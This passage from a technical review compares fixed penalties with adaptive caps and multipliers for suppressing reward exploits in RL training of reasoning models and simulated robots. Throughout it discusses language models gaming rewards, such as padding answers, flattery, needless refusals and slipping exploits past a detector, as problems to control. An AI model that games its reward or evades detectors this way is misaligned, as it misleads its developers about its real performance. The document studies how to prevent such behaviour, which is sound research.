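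That method was very sensitive to step size. The multiplier started at 0.001, and with a step of 0.0001, a 10-point drop in accuracy lowers it by only 0.00001 per update. This was too slow to prevent the model from collapsing, much as it did under a fixed weight. A step of 0.01 made the multiplier fluctuate but did no lasting harm, because the same drop in accuracy switches the penalty off in a single update. LACONIC was far less sensitive. Across a tenfold range of step sizes, its accuracy stayed between 47.6% and 48.3% and its length between 2,055 and 2,123 tokens. Its ceiling on λ and its lack of a penalty below the budget probably explain some of this stability.

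Liu, Zhao and colleagues also compared LACONIC with other designs on DeepScaleR. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, LACONIC reached 50.3% accuracy with 2,462 tokens. L1-Max reached 45.4% with 2,231, and the fixed penalty on correct answers reached 47.2% with 3,277. The comparison with L1-Max isn't quite like for like, because L1-Max is trained to meet many different budgets, which is harder.

Both teams' adaptive models averaged more tokens than their targets on the test problems. DeepScaleR averaged 1,643 tokens with a budget of 1,000, and LEASH averaged 5,873 with a target of 4,000. In training, LEASH had undershot, with answers settling near 2,000 tokens, half the cap. A cap on average length holds only for the mix of prompts used in training, and these test problems were harder.

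### Why hard problems lose most

*PACE* (2026) derives an upper limit on the penalty weight η when the penalty applies to every token. If a problem needs at least L tokens to solve, a correct answer earns at most 1 − η · L. This must be above zero, or the model does better by giving up immediately, so η must be below 1/L.

The weight η can be at most 0.002 for a problem that takes 500 tokens, but only 0.000125 for one that takes 8,000. At that lower weight, padding the 500-token answer to 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by only 0.06. The limit is lower still when the model often fails. If it solves the long problem one time in five, its average reward before the penalty is 0.2, and η has to be below 0.000025.

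*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) shows the conflict in practice. Raising the penalty coefficient from 0.2 to 0.3 improved accuracy on MATH500, a fairly easy set, by cutting redundant steps. On AIME25, a set of competition problems, every increase lowered accuracy, from 24.9% at a coefficient of 0.2 to 23.1% at 0.5.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues chose an average cap because it should be gentler, letting the policy use fewer tokens on easy problems and more on hard ones. But their method penalises only tokens above the budget, so nearly all the penalty falls on hard problems. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, answers were 35% shorter on AIME than after the same training without a penalty, but only 12% shorter on the easier MATH set.

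Accuracy held up on both sets at that budget. Halving the budget to 1,000 lowered AIME accuracy from 34.8% to 28.1%, but MATH accuracy only from 85.6% to 83.8%. The larger Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern: a budget of 1,000 lowered its accuracy by 7 points on AIME and 1 point on MATH, compared with training without a penalty.

Whether this counts as over-suppression depends on what the developer wants. Suppose 1,000 more tokens would raise the chance of solving one problem from 10% to 20%, and of solving another from 95% to 96%. With a penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens, the policy should use them on the first problem but not the second. In principle, applying the same penalty rate to every problem therefore gets the most correct answers from a given number of tokens. The policy will cut short its working on a hard problem when more tokens would raise the chance of solving it too slowly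 to outweigh the penalty. For a developer who cares most about hard problems, the penalty is then too high on those problems.

### Limits that depend on the prompt

The common remedy is to penalise length less on problems the model often gets wrong. *Just Enough Thinking* (2025) bases the strength of the penalty on the share of sampled answers to a prompt that are correct. In the simplest version, the strength is proportional to that share, so the penalty is nine times as strong for a problem solved 90% of the time as for one solved 10% of the time.

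Other methods vary the details:

- *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) charges nothing until accuracy on a prompt reaches a threshold. It then penalises tokens beyond the shortest correct answer, more heavily as accuracy rises.
- GRPO-λ, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes, penalises length only on the prompts with the highest share of correct answers, because penalising the rest can make accuracy collapse early in training.
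- *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) doesn't need a solve rate. Its length term is 1 + α / length^γ, which changes a lot between 100 and 200 tokens and hardly at all between 4,000 and 8,000.

The solve rate is a noisy measure of difficulty. With four samples per prompt, a problem that the model solves half the time will look impossible in one group out of 16 and trivial in another one out of 16. The solve rate also doesn't distinguish problems that need more thought from problems that are beyond the model, where long attempts are wasted. *Apriel-Reasoner* deals with this by relaxing the length penalty only for correct answers. It penalises wrong answers at a fixed rate and always applies the full penalty to answers that hit the maximum length.

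A lighter penalty on hard problems can also shift the accuracy loss to easier ones. *CODA* (2026) argues that penalties scaled by solve rate still only shorten responses, and may reduce accuracy in doing so.

*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) goes further and sometimes rewards length. It checks whether shorter or longer answers to each question tend to be more accurate, then subtracts length from the reward if shorter answers do better and adds it if longer ones do, measuring length as a fraction of the maximum. On questions where longer answers do better, a wrong answer of maximum length scores almost as high as a short correct one. Correct answers still rank first, but when every answer to a question is wrong, the only way to score higher is to write more, so the original exploit returns on the hardest questions.

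Prompt-dependent limits are harder to apply to the padding that Singhal and colleagues studied, because open-ended writing has no solve rate. A user can request a length, as with L1, but has to know how long the answer should be. A developer could instead use a gold reward to compare shorter and longer answers to the same prompt, and penalise length only where the shorter ones are at least as good. That requires gold-reward scores for several answers to every prompt, whereas a single weight or cap requires only a token count.

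## Evidence from simulated control, games and robots

Researchers who train robots and game characters have compared fixed penalties with caps for longer than language-model developers have. The quantities that robotics and games researchers penalise or cap are usually ones a simulator can measure exactly, such as motor torque or time spent in a danger zone.

They usually describe the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and earns a reward. Apart from chance, the next state depends only on the current state and the action. The constrained version adds a cost to each step and a limit d on the expected total:

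maximise E[total reward] subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

Both totals usually give later steps less weight, and a task can have several costs, each with its own limit. This is the capped objective from earlier with a cost in place of the exploit score, and the same multiplier update is usually used to enforce it.

### The same weight on different robots

In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a point mass, a four-legged robot called Ant and a simple humanoid. In one task, the agent earned a reward for running in a wide circle but incurred a cost whenever it left a safe area narrower than the circle. In another, it collected apples and had to avoid bombs.

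The experiments used fixed penalty weights of 1, 5 and 50. On the circle task, the Ant agent ignored the cost at a weight of 1 and committed huge violations. At a weight of 5, it kept the cost low but never learned to earn any reward. A weight between 1 and 5 might have worked, but the experiments didn't include one.

The paper's own method, CPO, doesn't need a hand-picked weight. At each update, it estimates how small changes to the policy would affect the reward and the cost. It then makes the change that most increases the reward while keeping the estimated cost within the limit and the policy close to the current one. If no such change exists, it makes one aimed only at reducing the cost. CPO calculates a new multiplier at each update instead of adjusting a running total. It kept the cost close to its limit in every task.

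Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, tested whether one penalty weight could work across six simulated robots. They limited average motor torque to 25% to prolong motor life, and compared four fixed weights with an adaptive multiplier. Each cell below gives average torque, then reward.

| Robot | No penalty | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 100 | Adaptive multiplier |
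|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 2.4%, 12 | 24.0%, 73 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 14.3%, 329 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 30.5%, 119 | 24.3%, 606 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, 0 | 13.9%, −2 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 16.7%, 957 | 15.2%, 1,032 |

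A weight of 0.1 worked well for Ant, which met the cap and kept 77% of its unpenalised reward. At the same weight, HalfCheetah was left with no reward, and Swimmer lost most of its reward without meeting the cap. None of the tested weights brought Humanoid within the cap. The fourth weight, 0.00001, was too small for every robot.

Tessler and colleagues suggest that a large fixed penalty is most harmful early in training. Rewards are small before a robot has learned to move, so the penalty outweighs them and the robot may learn to do very little. Starting the penalty multiplier at zero lets the robot learn to move first.

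This is good evidence that a weight tuned on one task can fail on another, but weaker evidence that fixed weights can't work, because the non-zero weights tested are at least 1,000 times apart. The adaptive multiplier also ended slightly over the cap on three robots. On Walker2d it did worse than no penalty on both measures, even though the unpenalised robot already met the cap.

Some results also conflict with the idealised theory, in which a higher weight can never increase the average cost. Swimmer used more torque at a weight of 0.1 than without a penalty. Humanoid earned nearly twice as much reward at 0.1 as without a penalty, so its unpenalised run can't have found the best policy. When training falls this far short of the optimum, a developer who searches for a weight by bisection may discard the wrong half of the interval.

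### Several requirements at once

In an experiment for video games, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, looked at how the search for weights grows with the number of requirements. An agent had to reach a goal while doing three other things:

- look at a marker 90% of the time
- stay out of lava 99% of the time
- avoid running out of energy 99% of the time

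They tried seven weights for each requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, and trained an agent for 3 million steps with each combination of weights. With only the marker requirement, all seven agents complied and many also reached the goal reliably. With the lava requirement added, only two of 49 agents met both requirements and performed well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 agents met them all and performed well.

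The number of requirements only partly explains the failures. Looking at a marker barely interferes with reaching a goal, whereas avoiding lava often means taking a different route. A search that added an easier second requirement might have found many more good agents. A finer grid or a better search method might also have succeeded, as Roy and colleagues partly acknowledge. Still, the search shows the practical problem, since a developer who tried seven weights each for padding, flattery and needless refusals would also need 343 training runs.

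Roy and colleagues propose giving each requirement its own cap and multiplier, so that one training run can adjust all the weights together. They also make every cost a yes-or-no measure of whether the behaviour occurs at a given step, so the cap is the share of steps on which it may occur, such as 1% for lava. They note that with other kinds of cost, researchers have had to train an unconstrained agent first to find a reasonable limit.

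Several multipliers can still crowd out the main task. Roy and colleagues stop them from growing without limit by making all the weights add up to one:

weight of requirement k = exp(z_k) / (exp(a) + exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Here z_k rises while the agent violates requirement k, a is a constant, and the main reward gets whatever weight remains. With three requirements and a set to 0, if one requirement has a z of 3 and the other two have a z of 0, the first gets 87% of the weight and the main reward gets 4%. The agent then learns almost nothing about its task until it complies. They therefore add a minimum success rate on the main task as another constraint, so that the task's weight can grow too.

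### Multipliers that react too late

Achiam and colleagues saw the lag described earlier when they compared CPO with an ordinary multiplier on the Ant circle task. With the multiplier, the constraint cost stayed close to its limit until around iteration 350, when the robot learned to run. The cost then rose sharply because the multiplier was still at a level suited to a robot that could barely move.

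Starting the multiplier higher doesn't reliably solve this. In the point mass task, a starting value of 1,000 kept the policy within the limit but could lose a lot of reward. The multiplier could also fall back before a robot discovers the behaviour it should restrain.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, made the multiplier respond faster by treating it as a control system. To the proportional–integral controller described earlier, they added a derivative term, which responds to changes in the cost:

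λ = K_I · (sum of past gaps) + K_P · (current gap) + K_D · (latest change in cost)

The gap is the cost minus the limit, and each of the three K values sets the strength of one term. Suppose the limit is 25 and the cost jumps from 10 to 20. An ordinary multiplier would not rise, because the policy is still within its limit. With a K_D of 0.05, the derivative term alone would add 0.5 to the penalty before the cost exceeds the limit.

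In one of their tasks, where the cost limit was 200, the cost and the ordinary multiplier oscillated throughout training. The new controller damped the oscillations and greatly reduced the violations. It also adds two values for the developer to choose, and Stooke and colleagues warn that the derivative term may cause instability.

Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, set the weights directly from how close a robot is to its limits. Their method, ROGER, uses no running total. For a walking robot that must limit how far it tilts sideways (roll) and forwards or backwards (pitch), the rule is:

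weight on speed = 1 − min(1, (roll / limit)² + (pitch / limit)²)

The tilt penalties share the remaining weight. If roll and pitch are both at half their limits, speed has a weight of 0.5 and each penalty has 0.25. If either reaches its limit, speed has no weight and the robot learns only to reduce its tilt. In practice, the rule uses estimates of roll and pitch that include a margin for random exploration.

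They trained a simulated 60-kilogram robot to walk, with both limits set at 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. They chose the settings for every method by grid search.

| Method | Steps over the limit during training | Final speed |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned fixed penalty | 3 in 25,000 | about 0.3 m/s |
| CRPO | 0 in 25,000 | about 0.3 m/s |
| ROGER | 1 in 50,000 | 0.6 m/s |

CRPO is an earlier method that trains only on the penalties whenever the cost exceeds its limit by more than a set tolerance. With an ordinary multiplier, the robot tilted by up to about 20 degrees. Without a penalty, it tilted by more than 30 degrees but walked no faster than with ROGER.

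A well-tuned fixed penalty kept the robot within its limits better than an ordinary multiplier did. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong object mainly to the work of tuning the penalty. Reward functions for walking robots can have as many as 16 terms with 11 different weights, and adjusting a single setting may take four more training runs, each of which risks a fall if the robot is physical.

They then trained the physical robot from scratch in five trials of almost an hour each, and it never fell. ROGER works best when the ideal behaviour incurs almost no penalty, as when a robot walks upright. It couldn't stop a simulated one-legged hopper from falling, but the hopper travelled 20% further than under the standard reward and used less than half the torque.

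CRPO's lack of violations may also depend on this robot and its controller. In another study that Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong cite, a four-legged robot trained with CRPO had about 960 violations per 1,000 episodes.

### How the older methods compare now

In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots must reach goals, press buttons or push objects while avoiding hazards. Stooke and colleagues recount that simple multiplier methods matched or outperformed CPO on these tasks, which weakened the case for CPO's more complicated updates. They then reported the best results on the benchmark with their own controller.

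In 2026, Belouadah and colleagues reran many of these methods on Safety Gymnasium, a newer set of similar tasks. They compared them with their own method, CSPO, which adds the extra penalty described earlier while the policy exceeds the cap. The cap was 25 in all nine tasks. The table shows the reward for six of them, with the cost in brackets.

| Task | Ordinary multiplier | PID multiplier | CPO | CSPO |
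|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,190 (25.3) | 3,056 (19.6) | 3,232 (24.5) |
| Humanoid | 6,415 (25.5) | 6,417 (26.4) | 6,213 (18.3) | 6,497 (18.0) |
| Hopper | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) | 1,639 (28.1) | 1,692 (7.1) |
| CarGoal | 27.7 (26.8) | 6.2 (24.6) | 26.7 (27.4) | 27.1 (24.0) |
| PointButton | 9.1 (24.1) | 1.4 (24.0) | 7.0 (25.0) | 10.2 (24.4) |
| PointGoal | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) | 22.6 (26.9) | 23.8 (23.7) |

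The ordinary multiplier stayed within the cap or exceeded it by less than two points in all six tasks, and its reward was close to the best in most of them. The exception was Hopper, where its reward was only 607 and runs differed widely. CPO exceeded the cap in three tasks, although it is designed to control the cost at every update.

The PID multiplier kept the cost near the cap, but in the last three tasks its reward was only 15% to 29% of the ordinary multiplier's. The cause may be poorly chosen controller settings rather than a flaw in the method. Either way, the strong results from 2020 weren't repeated on this benchmark, so a damped multiplier still needs tuning.

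CSPO met the cap in all nine tasks and usually earned the most reward. On HalfCheetah, however, a 2020 method called FOCOPS earned 43% more and also met the cap. Belouadah and colleagues set CSPO's strength setting, α, to 0.85 for movement tasks and 0.3 for navigation tasks. A higher value brought the policy back within the cap faster but temporarily lowered the reward.

They also suggest setting α automatically, by dividing the cost's excess over the cap by the cap itself, up to a maximum of 1. With a cap of 25, a cost of 30 would give an α of 0.2, and a cost of 50 or more would give 1. The extra penalty would then get stronger as the violation grew, until α reached 1.

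### Limiting the worst episodes without becoming too cautious

In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) limit only the amount by which an episode's cost exceeds the budget, max(0, cost − budget), to avoid large violations in individual episodes. This is the same idea as Peng and colleagues' rule for language models, applied to the total cost of an episode.

An ordinary multiplier can never fall under that rule, so they subtract a small tolerance before each update:

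λ ← max(0, λ + step · (average excess − tolerance))

The multiplier can fall once the average excess is below the tolerance. The agent also tracks how much of its budget it has used, so it can act more cautiously when little is left.

Experiments on a driving task with a budget of 25 tested limits on the average cost and on the excess. Some agents trained for that budget alone, and others trained on random budgets from 0 to 30.

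| Limit applies to | Budgets in training | Reward | Average cost | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | One | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% |
| Excess | One | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |
| Average cost | Many | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% |
| Excess | Many | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% |

With a single budget, limiting the excess almost eliminated episodes with a cost above 25 but reduced the reward by 18%. The average cost fell to 2.9, so the agent left most of its budget unused. This is probably because costs vary by chance, so an agent has to aim well below the limit to avoid exceeding it. In a language model, the same behaviour would over-suppress the penalised feature if that feature were also useful.

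Training on many budgets reduced this caution. Limiting the excess then lowered the reward by only 2% and cut the share of episodes over budget by about three-quarters. The episodes that still went over budget had an average cost of 31.4, compared with 46.0 under the average limit.

In this comparison, both average-cost agents earned more reward than their excess-limited counterparts and still met the average cap. This doesn't support Moghimi and Ávila Pires's argument that stricter limits can improve performance even when only the average matters. Their full method beat the existing methods on all 16 navigation tasks, but it also uses a network that predicts the range of possible outcomes, so the stricter limit may not explain the improvement.

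Because the budget is an input to the policy, a developer can change it after training, much as a user of L1 can ask for a different length. In a harder driving task, Moghimi and Ávila Pires gave the agent separate budgets for entering hazards, touching vases and moving them. With a budget of 15 for each, it earned a reward of 14.2 at a total cost of 12.5. An agent with a single combined budget earned a reward of 12.5 at a total cost of 17.2. A developer with several exploit features could try capping each one separately, but would need to choose a sensible limit for each.

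### What carries over to language models

The difficulty of tuning weights is the finding that carries over most clearly to language models. A weight that worked well for one robot failed on another, and the best weights in Liu, Bo and colleagues' edited reward models similarly varied 15-fold. Searching for several weights at once is also likely to be impractical for language models because each training run is expensive.

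The cost measurements carry over less easily to language models. A language model can lower its exploit score by finding an exploit that the detector misses, whereas a robot can lower its measured torque only by using less torque. Tessler et al. and Roy et al. both present constraints as a remedy for reward hacking, but their experiments limit torque and unwanted behaviour that the simulator reports correctly. The experiments show that a multiplier can control a correctly measured quantity, but they don't show that this control stops an agent from exploiting a flawed reward. In language-model training, the closest equivalents to these measurements are token counts and checks for edited test files.

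It's also easier to choose a cap when it has a physical meaning. An engineer can work out how far a robot may tilt before it falls, but an internal padding score has no comparable limit. Even in robotics, some caps are only conventions, such as the cap of 25 in Safety Gymnasium. Roy and colleagues' use of rates could help, because a developer can more easily justify allowing refusals on 2% of harmless prompts than an average refusal score of 0.2, provided the cap accounts for the detector's errors.

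Violations during training matter much more for a robot that can fall over than for a language model. A padded answer that is produced only during training does no direct harm, so a language-model developer can often accept a temporary overshoot if the final model meets the cap. But if the multiplier rises too slowly, the exploit may spread before the penalty becomes effective. This could cause lasting problems by leaving few honest answers for training to reinforce.

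Robots in these studies usually start with no skills, so heavy fixed penalties are especially damaging. A language model can already write useful answers before reinforcement learning, and a KL penalty helps keep it close to that starting point. The model is therefore less likely to learn to do nothing, though Su and Cardie's fixed length penalty did make a reasoning model collapse. The KL penalty also brings language-model training closer to the setting in which every cap has an equivalent fixed penalty weight. A tuned fixed weight would therefore probably do better on a language model than the robot failures suggest.
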